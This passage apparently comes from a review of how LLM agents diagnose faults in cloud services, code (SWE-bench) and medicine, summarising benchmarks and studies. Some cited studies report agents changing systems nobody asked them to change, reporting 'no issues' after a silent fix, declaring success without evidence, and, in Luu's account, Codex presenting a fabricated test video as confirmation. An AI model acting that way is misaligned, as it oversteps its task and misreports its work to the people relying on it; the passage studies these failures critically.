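The agent can query performance figures, search logs, follow a request from program to program, and use kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, both to inspect the cluster and to change it. It first submits a written diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair. Each submission has its own scoring method:

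- **Diagnosis.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's diagnosis with the true cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern where the fault is, three what it is, and three whether the diagnosis covers the right components and symptoms. A pass takes seven favourable answers, so a diagnosis that gets a whole group wrong fails.
- **Mitigation.** Ordinary software checks that the fault has gone and that the application is healthy again, for instance by measuring how many user requests succeed. This is a stricter test than whether service is back.

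The judging model agreed with a human expert, one of the paper's co-authors, on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses (κ = 0.90). GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on only 85 of the same diagnoses (κ = 0.70), so the pass rates depend somewhat on the choice of judge.

Clark and colleagues tested three agents. Stratus, built specifically for this kind of work, was tested with Sonnet 4.6 and with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) are general coding agents. Each combination of agent and model had three attempts of up to 30 minutes at every problem in each condition, or 270 attempts without noise and 270 with it.

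### Looking first, then settling early

On average, the agents ran between 19 and 28 read-only kubectl commands before the first one that changed the cluster. By this measure they resemble Schaafstal's expert operators more than her novices, who jumped to repairs. Read-only commands also took little effort to run, and the agents used them freely, as the Risø technicians did when taking readings at their benches.

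Clark and colleagues asked for a diagnosis before the mitigation, so the agents may have investigated first only because the task was set up that way. Their count also treats some checks as changes. About a fifth of Codex's "write" commands started a temporary program to test network connections. Codex had the fewest reads before its first write, about 19, but it may have investigated for longer than that before attempting a repair.

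The agents settled on a cause early even when they investigated for longer. Clark and colleagues found that all of them treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In one problem, the front end of an online shop was missing a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the system that records request traces. An agent then raised the memory limit, which had no effect on the fault.

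That memory limit had already been low when the shop was working, and a condition that was present during normal operation seldom explains a new failure by itself. An agent that asked what had changed would have had good reason to doubt that the limit was the cause. These agents stopped at something unrelated to the fault, whereas the four pilots who stopped at the artificial horizon had at least found one of the fault's effects.

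In another problem, somebody had set an invalid password on a database, and a program that depended on it kept crashing because it could not log in. Agents often blamed a memory shortage here too, even though they had seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the program's own connection failed, which fits a login problem much better than a memory problem. In one run, the agent several times mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still submitted the memory explanation.

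This is premature closure. Trying the password would have distinguished between the two explanations. Clark and colleagues contrast the agents with human engineers, who they say would investigate several hypotheses at once. But they did not test any human engineers, and Smith's pilots also tended to pursue one idea at a time, although they were better at dropping an idea that a reading contradicted.

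Noise gave the agents more anomalies to mistake for the fault. The share of correct diagnoses fell by about 10 percentage points for Stratus with Sonnet, Claude Code and Codex, and by 2 points for Stratus with Kimi, which had diagnosed far fewer faults without noise. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

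### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

SREGym scores the diagnosis and the repair separately, so it can show how often an agent fixed a fault that it had not correctly explained. The last column of this table follows from the others:

| Agent | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
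| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 77.0% | 44.3% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1% | 69.9% | 24.6% | 36% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 85.8% | 60.4% | 30% |
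| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 77.5% | 39.1% | 26% |

Take Stratus with Sonnet and no noise. It diagnosed 61.5% of its attempts correctly and repaired 89.2% of those, which is 54.9% of all attempts. It diagnosed the other 38.5% wrongly and still repaired 61.5% of them, which is another 23.7%. The share of its repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis is therefore

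23.7 / (54.9 + 23.7) = 30%.

So a successful repair is only modest evidence that the agent understood the fault. This agent's diagnosis has a 61.5% chance of being right before the outcome of the repair is known, and a 70% chance if the repair worked.

Clark and colleagues saw agents reach a repair after a wrong diagnosis in two ways. In one, the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that usually helps, and the action worked whatever the cause. Symptomatic search can end this way for people too, as when a technician resets a tripped relay. In an extreme case, a program that just keeps restarting everything can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place. SREGym checks that the fault is gone, which is meant to rule out such repairs.

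In other runs, the agent tried a repair, saw that the failure persisted, and formed a new hypothesis. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also ran more read commands during the repair phase after a wrong diagnosis, 66 compared with 17. Stratus with Kimi barely changed its behaviour, making 1.90 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.79 after a correct one, and it recovered from far fewer of its wrong diagnoses. The developers whom Li and Coblenz observed also learned from failed fixes. Stratus can work this way because it can undo a failed repair before trying the next, whereas a technician can't undo some repairs, such as cutting a cable to length.

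The retries need time and a clear signal of failure. With noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its overall repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time in these runs. They describe repair as more robust to noise than diagnosis. This is true of the other three combinations of agent and model, but Stratus with Sonnet, which had the best repair rate, saw that rate fall more than its diagnosis rate.

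The 30% probably overstates how many repairs agents made without knowing what was wrong. A diagnosis that named the right component and defect but got all three questions about the defect's effects wrong would score six out of nine and count as wrong. SREGym also doesn't score what the agent believed by the time it finished, so an agent that corrected its explanation halfway through the repair is still counted as wrong.

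Repair rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis, and Clark and colleagues also take this as a sign that a correct diagnosis guides the repair. Some of that gap must come from the faults themselves, because a fault that is hard to explain is often hard to fix. It would be fairer to compare correct and wrong diagnoses of the same fault. A correct diagnosis was not enough on its own, since Codex failed to repair almost a quarter of the faults it had diagnosed correctly.

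### A failing disk and a retry storm

Thirteen of the 90 problems use kinds of fault that earlier benchmarks lacked, and the agents did much worse on them. Without noise, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28% of attempts, Stratus with Sonnet in 18% and Codex in 15%, compared with 58–64% on problems taken from older benchmarks. These scores may be imprecise because the sample is small. Claude Code scored 49% on the same 13 problems with noise added, although the noise probably didn't help.

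One fault makes a disk return occasional errors when a program reads a file. The databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error". In nine attempts without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis satisfied more than two of the nine questions, and none identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections from a program that stores frequently used data, users overloading that program, or the application handling the error badly. None suggested the usual disk checks, such as reading the operating system's log of hardware errors.

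All of these explanations are about software, so checking more of them could not have found the fault. Gettys and his co-authors found the same weakness in people's lists of causes. A topographic search might have helped, since it doesn't require thinking of disks first. If databases on the other machines were still healthy, comparing them with the crashed ones would have pointed to the faulty machine before anyone suspected a cause.

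Other problems involve metastable failures, which keep going after the event that started them has passed. One of them unfolds like this:

1. The application's settings give each internal request only 50 milliseconds to succeed and allow 30 retries.
2. Users send 3,000 requests a second, which leaves little spare capacity.
3. A short burst of other work slows the processors, and requests begin to time out.
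4. The application sends each of them again. If every request used all its retries, 3,000 requests a second would become 93,000 attempts.
5. The burst ends, but the retries alone now keep the application overloaded.

In these problems, Clark and colleagues pair a bad setting in the application with a limit on its processing power or memory. The limit causes no error message, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the configuration. Agents reliably found the bad setting but almost never found the limit. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent named both and explained how they worked together.

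An agent or person who stops after finding one cause will always fail here. De Kleer and Williams's diagnostic program avoided this by using a model to detect when a single fault could not explain the readings. The agents had no such model, but they sometimes ended the failure anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the backlog of retries. The limit presumably stayed the same, just as the worn bearing stayed in the conveyor when Joel reset the relay.

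In a related problem, a bad setting makes programs pause far too often to reclaim unused memory. One agent never looked at the setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and another program that was finishing its own work in microseconds, and it concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction. This would have accounted for the delay, but the rule did not exist, and a command that lists such rules would have shown this. The agent had named netem, a Linux tool that engineers mostly use to imitate slow networks in tests. It may have been guessing what fault a tester would introduce, which a technician in a real factory has no reason to do.

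### Changes that nobody requested

Every SREGym problem contains a fault, and every agent knows that it will have to repair something. Alarms can be false, so an engineer who looks into one doesn't know whether anything needs repair. *Between Promise and Pain* (Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, comes closer to that situation, although the models it tested, GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The study asked agents to check whether an application had any problems and, if so, to list three suspected programs and explain the choice. The agents could change the system, but the request did not mention repairs.

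Some changed it anyway. In one run, the configuration set Kubernetes to run zero copies of a program that handled user accounts. The agent correctly found that no copies were running, started one, and reported that there were no issues. This restored service, but the agent left the faulty configuration file as it was, so the next deployment would bring the failure back. The user would not know to expect this, because the agent had reported no issues.

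In other runs, the researchers planted no fault. A database had started a little later than a program that used it, so the log contained some connection errors from before the database was ready. A later line in the same log showed that everything had then started correctly. The agents processed about five times as much text per step as they did when there was a real fault, and spent many steps testing the network. In the worst cases, one agent tried to alter the cluster's address-lookup service, which had nothing to do with the errors, and another tried to add an index to the database. An agent correctly concluded only once that the system was healthy. These runs show that agents can change a healthy system, but Cornacchia and colleagues don't report how often they did.

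Aircraft crews also remove units that turn out to be working, but usually after someone has seen a real symptom. These agents started from old error messages and never confirmed that any symptom was still present, which expert troubleshooters normally do first.

Agents also tend to skip the check at the end of a job. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from Berkeley and IBM, sorted the mistakes in ITBench trajectories into 14 types. Faulty verification, such as declaring success without evidence, was nearly universal. Many agents also misjudged when to stop, either giving up too soon or carrying on after they should have finished. The researchers recommend letting ordinary software, rather than the model, close an incident, and only when the alert has cleared and the measurements are back to normal. Schaafstal's novices also failed to evaluate their work, but an engineer can add this check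 to the software around an agent more easily than train a novice to do it.

### Newer models

Models have improved quickly since the SREGym experiments. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, give results for SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. These are the best scores that any agent had reached with each model by mid-October 2026, counting only attempts with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair:

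| Model | Correct diagnosis and repair |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |

Devin Oncall, an agent made by Cognition, got the top scores, and another agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A perfect score rules out much of what went wrong with older models on these faults, including repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about other faults, because an agent that fails on one fault in ten still has a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of handling 17 in a row.

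Rachleff and colleagues say that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. They attribute this to old, complicated systems and the large volume of data. Their remedy is a second agent that checks the first one's recent reasoning and results for mistakes such as ignoring contrary evidence or confusing a trigger with the underlying problem. For instance, it would treat a recent software release as a possible cause that still needs checking. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) describes a similar weakness from experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. Claude was extremely good at searching logs but had trouble telling causes from coincidences.

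Agents score lower on benchmarks with more data. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* contains 1,079 expert-validated incidents in a system of 19 microservices with 50 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best models identified the cause in 25% of cases, and agents named an implausible cause in up to 40%.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning, because well-chosen observations can account for much of it. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system with no LLM agent. An ordinary program collects the same kinds of evidence from every part of the cluster and summarises them. Jev, a model that can only choose among options supplied to it, picks the component that looks most suspicious. The program gathers more detail about that component, and Jev decides whether it is the source of the problem, affected by a problem elsewhere,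 or unrelated. If the component is affected by a problem elsewhere, the program moves on to whatever that component depends on.

This system diagnosed the fault correctly in 80 of 105 attempts (five on each of 21 SREGym-Lite faults), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. In one case, a program kept running out of memory because its limit was 16 megabytes instead of the 256 specified in its template. The collector flagged the mismatch and a cluster rule that could rewrite the limit, and Jev chose the mismatch as the key evidence. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, the collector had already done a large part of the diagnosis. The collector followed the kind of fixed routine that Goodstein recommended to nuclear operators.

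The routine had drawbacks too. The system got 16 faults right every time and five wrong every time, so rerunning it would not have helped with any of those five. It also never attempted a repair, so it had no chance to learn from one that failed.

### Diviner and real incidents at Meta

Meta uses an agent called Diviner when its systems for ranking and recommending content fail. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent has helped with several thousand incidents. It only advises the people who choose and carry out the mitigation.

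Several of Diviner's rules address mistakes seen in the benchmarks. It keeps a written list of hypotheses, marks each one as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind that verdict. If a query times out, the agent must not treat the missing data as a sign that the symptom is absent. It can use past incidents to suggest a hypothesis, but not as evidence for it. A separate review agent checks the proposed conclusion and turns any unsupported claim into a question to investigate. When time runs out, Diviner can return an incomplete assessment with the next test to run, so it has less reason to invent an answer.

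Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the incidents that Meta could score, and pointed investigators in a useful direction in 60%. A typical investigation took about 15 minutes, and in a more recent group of about 100 incidents the first useful hypothesis typically came after seven minutes. Diviner did best on faults in infrastructure, hardware and networks, where it found the exact cause in 55% of incidents, whereas the SREGym agents could not handle a failing disk. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Diviner's strong result to data that often shows the chain of causes directly. It did worst, at 25%, on failures caused by experiments that Meta was rolling out to users, where it needed a record of who had received which version and when.

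To find out whether the rules help, Ghosh and colleagues replayed past incidents with the same Claude model, once on its own and once inside Diviner. Diviner's average score for finding the exact cause was 30%, 11 points higher than Claude's alone (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), and it took about half the time. But the comparison tested all of Diviner at once, including procedures written by Meta's engineers, so the improvement may come from their local knowledge rather than from the rules. Consistent with this, Diviner scored no higher than Claude alone on how well its claims were supported, which its rules about evidence should have improved.

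At Meta, teams that had added their own procedures to Diviner also restored service about 52% sooner in incidents where they used it. Teams that had not added procedures restored service 0–10% sooner. Incidents were not assigned to the two groups at random, and Ghosh and colleagues note that staffing or the mix of incidents may account for part of the difference.

An engineer deciding whether to check Diviner's answer or act on it has a rough value for p. Suppose the answer has a 45% chance of being right and calls for a 5-minute rollback that does no harm if the answer is wrong. By the earlier rule, checking first is worthwhile only if the check and any delay take less than 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 minutes in total. If a wrong intervention would waste two hours instead, up to 66 minutes of checking would be justified. The true value of p is probably somewhat higher than 45% when Diviner names a definite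 cause, since some of its other answers are openly incomplete.

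## How LLM agents debug code

A coding agent usually works on a private copy of a program, so its mistakes do less immediate harm than those of an agent repairing a live service. Most studies of these agents use SWE-bench, a benchmark made from issues that users reported in open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. After the agent finishes, the benchmark runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of these failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and the rest passed before and should still pass. The most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 Python tasks that human reviewers screened.

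### The repair cycle and the price of an edit

A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the report (a check).
2. It searches the code for the relevant files and reads them (a check).
3. It tries to reproduce the bug by writing and running a short script that should trigger it. This is also a check, as long as the script leaves the program itself alone.
4. It edits the source code (an intervention).
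5. It runs the script again, and perhaps the project's own tests (a check).
6. It submits the patch, meaning the set of changed lines. This is an intervention with larger consequences, because other people may now add the patch to the program they use.

Agents often repeat steps 2 to 5 before submitting. An edit in step 4 is easy to undo because version control software stores earlier versions of every file and can restore them with one command. Hutter and Pradel (2026) add in *AgentStepper* that agents typically edit a local copy and transfer the changes only if they consider the run successful. Before that transfer, a wrong edit wastes little more than the time it takes to make and test.

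This weakens the case for diagnosing first. Suppose an agent's proposed fix is 40% likely to be right, and making the edit and running the tests takes 2 minutes. By the check-or-act rule, another check is worth making first only if it takes less than 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes. Trying the edit is like swapping a plug-in vacuum tube without testing it, as the Risø technicians did.

But a failed edit can be less informative than a check. If a test still fails after an edit, the agent may have been wrong about the cause, or it may have been right but made the change badly. Version control also restores only files, not database records that a test run deleted.

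### When the first edit comes

Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, looked for the first source-code edit in 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on SWE-bench Verified. In the 476 runs that had one, the median first edit came 60% of the way through the run. Before that edit, the agent spent most of its time exploring the code, reproducing the bug and testing.

To find out how good the first edits were, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. Besides Verified, they used a multilingual version of the benchmark and a harder one called Pro. These figures cover runs that reached a correct patch at some point:

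| Model | Tasks | Median step of first edit | First edit already correct | Average number of patches until correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 30 | 82% | 1.3 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 36 | 70% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 34 | 66% | 1.7 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 45 | 48% | 2.8 |
| Seed-OSS | Pro | 17 | 38% | 3.6 |

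Counting only successful runs overstates how often the first edit was correct. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, so its first edit was correct in about 36% of all its runs on them.

The agents also kept working after they had a correct patch. In successful runs by Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35–60% of the steps came afterwards, mostly for testing and rereading. The agents had some reason to continue, because they could not see the hidden tests and so did not know they had finished. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

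### Whether successful runs differ in order or only in length

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents and found that their failed runs had between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps than their successful ones. This could mean that failing agents keep taking steps without making progress, or that hard tasks take more steps and fail more often.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) separated these explanations using 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. When they compared each agent's own runs, the failed runs were longer than the successful ones for all 19 agents. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Length is therefore a poor indicator of whether a run is going well, because it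 rises with the difficulty of the task and the agents that succeed where others fail also tend to take more steps.

The order of steps seemed to matter more. Agents that took more steps before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of +0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). The agent with Claude 3 Opus usually started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while one with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about the ninth step and solved more than three quarters.

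Two runs of nearly equal length show the difference. In both, the task was to fix a bug that made Django, a framework for building websites, lose precision when formatting certain numbers. An agent with Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and succeeded in 37 actions. The same agent with GPT-4 took 36 actions. It found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

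These results still don't show that waiting causes success. Each agent made its first edit at about the same point on easy and hard tasks, so the correlation reflects differences between the 19 agents, not between careful and hasty runs by the same agent. A stronger model may read first and also understand more of what it reads. Van Gog and her co-authors' comparison of better and worse students had the same weakness. In Cim and colleagues' figures, GPT-6 Luna made its first edit 21 steps earlier than Qwen3-Coder on the same benchmark, and its first edits were about as accurate.

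Research on human programmers also suggests that reading code for longer does not in itself help. In experiments published by Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson in 1986, skilled programmers found bugs faster and more reliably than novices, largely because they formed better hypotheses after studying less of the code. Novices often added new bugs while looking for the original one, much like GPT-4 in its run on the Django bug. Such loops of edits and errors have become rarer, though. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that they made up under 4% of failures for the models it tested, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in an earlier study of different tasks.

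Patel and colleagues came closer to testing whether the order of diagnosis and repair matters. Their software blocks an agent's first source-code edit and sends the record so far to a second model, which writes a repair plan that names the likely cause. The agent then continues with that plan. With Qwen3-Coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, this raised the solve rate on Verified by 16.8%. Plans written before that point were based on too little evidence, and plans written after it had to reverse changes the agent had already built on.

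The planner was a stronger model, so the gain may have come from its better reasoning, and the pause may have added little. But the planner had no tools and saw only what the agent had already found. In the runs it rescued, the agent had apparently collected enough evidence to fix the bug but had drawn the wrong conclusion or none at all.

### Reproducing the bug before repairing it

Reproducing a bug confirms that the symptom is real and lets the agent test its repair. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examined how often agents reproduce bugs, using agents with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. Agents that followed a fixed workflow wrote a reproduction script for practically every task, while most of those that chose their own steps wrote one less often. For the two agents the researchers examined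 more closely, the script triggered the bug in only 41–57% of tasks.

A script that triggers the bug can still be too narrow to show that a patch is correct. For SWE-agent, 17–26% of patches passed the agent's own script but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow.

*RepoLaunch* found that when newer agents failed to reproduce a bug, it was mostly because they did not know how to run the project. Reading the relevant code before trying to reproduce the bug can also help. Ceka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 30 scripts to reproduce each of 50 bugs, and telling it which files and functions were relevant raised the number of scripts that worked from 614 to 697 out of 1,500.

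When there is no bug report, noticing the symptom becomes the hardest part of debugging. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents must find bugs by using a program. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the faulty feature, but only 50.0% identified the wrong behaviour. Most of those went on to find the cause (43.8% of all runs) and fix it (41.0%). Some agents never tried the action that exposed the bug, and others triggered the bug without recognising it.

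Trying to reproduce a bug also matters when the bug no longer exists. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, with the developers' fixes already applied to the code. The agents should have left the code alone, but five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed it in 35–65% of cases. Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before any editing in 49% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, and in 30% of the runs where it changed the code.

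Telling agents to reproduce the bug first was not enough to prevent unnecessary edits. With that instruction, Sonnet reproduced before editing in 70% of runs, up from 42.5%, and recognised more often that the bug was gone. But it left the code alone in 65.5% of cases, barely more than the 65.0% without the instruction. The figure rose to 80.5% when the instruction also said to make no changes if the bug was absent. Without that addition, the agents had apparently treated an edit as the only way to finish the job, whatever they found when they checked for the bug.

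But the longer instruction also made Sonnet more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues tried 150 tasks in which a weaker model had left an incorrect fix. Sonnet wrongly made no change in 71% of these without any special instruction, and in 81% with the longer one.

Agents don't need to write new tests to succeed either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and solved 359 of 500, the same number as before. GPT-5.2 may have been checking its work all along, since an agent can run existing tests or short commands without creating a file.

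The test files that agents did write contained more commands that displayed a value than commands that compared one with an expected value. Agents were using these files partly to see what the program was doing.

That may be why they seldom open a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so the user can go through it line by line. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), three models had to locate faults in programs. On programs the researchers had rewritten, the models chose the debugger in 0.2–6.2% of attempts and otherwise ran the code or just read it. Encouraging them to use it raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, but accuracy was already near its ceiling, so a debugger could not have added much. A debugger may help with harder repairs, though making one available is apparently not enough. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) describes an earlier system in which debugger commands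 did not help the main agent but improved repairs when given to a specialised second agent.

A reproduction can also be false. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find which change had introduced a user interface bug. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but repeating the steps by hand gave a different result. The video came from an artificial browser environment set up to produce a fake failure. The incident shows why a reviewer should rerun a reproduction in the real program before relying on it, though it is one person's experience with a model that is now old and doesn't indicate how often this happens.

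### Patches that pass the tests and leave the fault

A test checks what a program does with particular inputs. A patch can make the test pass but leave the faulty code in place, much as resetting the relay restarted the conveyor without fixing the fault.

*PatchBench* (2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby's compiler translates a program into instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. The compiler used the wrong number, 14, in a condition for packing a call's arguments together, so it could produce malformed instructions. With certain inputs, the virtual machine then read memory out of bounds and crashed.

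The crash report pointed only to the virtual machine. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, but the agent added a check where the virtual machine had crashed. This stopped the known crash, so a test using only that input would pass. But the virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had protected only one. The compiler also still produced malformed instructions for inputs that did not cause a crash.

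Other studies give a rough idea of how common incomplete repairs are. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examined 50 test-passing patches from each of two agents and found that 7 from one and 5 from the other missed part of what the developers had intended. One researcher judged all the patches and knew which version of the agent had written each. Some of the incomplete patches passed because, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) explains, SWE-bench runs only the tests that developers changed along with their fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found more incomplete patches by adding tests. One of these patches was meant to make a type of mathematical object work properly when programmers extended it, but it updated only one of the ways to create such an object.

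Better tests catch this kind of mistake. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some Mac screens. When a user saved a figure, the library stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again with each reload. The developers fixed this with three lines that stored the original value instead. The best agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. Its patch failed the tests, and none of the 19 agents solved the task.

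This was one of 12 tasks that needed only a small change to one file and that no agent solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12, but in ten it misjudged which part of the program should change or how far the change should go. Majgaonkar and colleagues likewise found that in 59–81% of failed runs, the agent had edited every file that the developers changed. These agents often find the faulty area but still fail to fix it. Like the technicians at Risø, they can locate a fault without knowing how it produces the symptom, and in code this can lead them to make the repair in the wrong place.

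### When trial and error is enough

If tests are fast and catch nearly every wrong patch, guessing can be a sensible strategy. Suppose an agent's guesses are right 5% of the time and each takes a minute to try. With perfect tests, it would find a correct patch in 20 minutes on average. If diagnosing the bug took half an hour, guessing would be quicker. Li and Coblenz observed that professional programmers often tested ideas this way too.

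Imperfect tests change the answer. Say a correct patch always passes, a wrong one passes 5% of the time, and the agent submits the first patch that passes:

| Chance that each patch is correct | Average number of attempts | Share of submitted patches that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 17% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 49% |

The tests are the same in every row, but each wrong attempt is another chance for a bad patch to pass them. An agent that guesses blindly therefore needs much better tests than one that has diagnosed the fault. If wrong patches passed only 0.1% of the time, even the agent in the last row would submit a wrong patch less than 2% of the time.

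Coding agents often lack tests that good. A new bug usually has no test of its own, or the developers would have caught it, so the agent has to write one. If the agent misunderstands the bug, it can build the same mistake into both the patch and the test, and far more than 5% of wrong patches will then pass.

Trial and error also works badly when the symptom is intermittent. Suppose two parts of a program sometimes run in the wrong order, which makes a test fail one time in five. After an edit that fixes nothing, the test will still pass three times in a row 51% of the time (0.8³). To bring that below 1%, the agent would have to run the test 21 times after every edit, so finding out why the order varies may be quicker.

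## How LLM agents diagnose by asking questions

An agent that advises a patient or the owner of a broken pump usually cannot take readings itself, so it checks by asking questions. The answer it commits to is its intervention, because the person will probably act on it. A wrong answer could lead them to take the wrong drug or replace a working part. Most research on diagnosis by questioning comes from medicine, where exam questions and published case reports supply thousands of problems with known answers.

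### Answering instead of asking

In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), early chat models asked no questions in most cases, even when they could. Each model got a multiple-choice medical question with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while a simulated patient held the other facts. GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of the answers right from the initial facts alone, but 42.2% when it could ask questions first. It repeated questions, asked some that the patient's record could not answer, and had trouble using the resulting conversation. Adding a separate step, in which the model rated its confidence and gave reasons before deciding whether to answer, raised its accuracy to 50.2%. With all the facts from the start, it got 55.8% right.

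Newer models still tend to answer too soon. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on health questions. When a question lacked context that doctors considered necessary but contained no sign of danger, the models gave inappropriately direct answers 73–96% of the time. For example, when a patient described recurrent hand tremors without saying when or why they happened, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice. The rate was only 5–36% when the missing context came with signs of an emergency, so the models held back mainly in response to danger and much less in response to missing information.

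Handler and colleagues also removed the correct option from exam questions and told the models that they could decline to choose. The models still chose a wrong option 53–82% of the time. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when unsure reduced the average rate of wrong choices from about 70% to 48%. This mistake is more like Marta's problem when the fault was missing from her list of modules and every set of readings still pointed to one of them. It differs from premature closure because no further evidence could have made any of the options right.

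### Stopping too soon or knowing too little

A model that gives a wrong diagnosis early may have stopped too soon, or it may not know enough medicine to do better with more evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a benchmark that can separate these explanations. It contains 1,050 cases from published reports. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses and then receives one piece of evidence per turn, about 26 per case. After each piece, it either waits for the next or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case. The model does not choose what to ask, so poor questions cannot explain its mistakes in timing.

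Each case has an annotated point of sufficiency, the first turn at which the evidence leaves only one candidate diagnosis. In one case, a man had been losing hearing in his right ear for a year. The first eight findings, which included a dull eardrum and muddy material in the middle ear, left several diagnoses possible. The ninth, a tangle of branching fungal threads seen under the microscope, identified a fungus ball. Three language models independently marked the point of sufficiency in every case, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. The point came at turn 21 on average.

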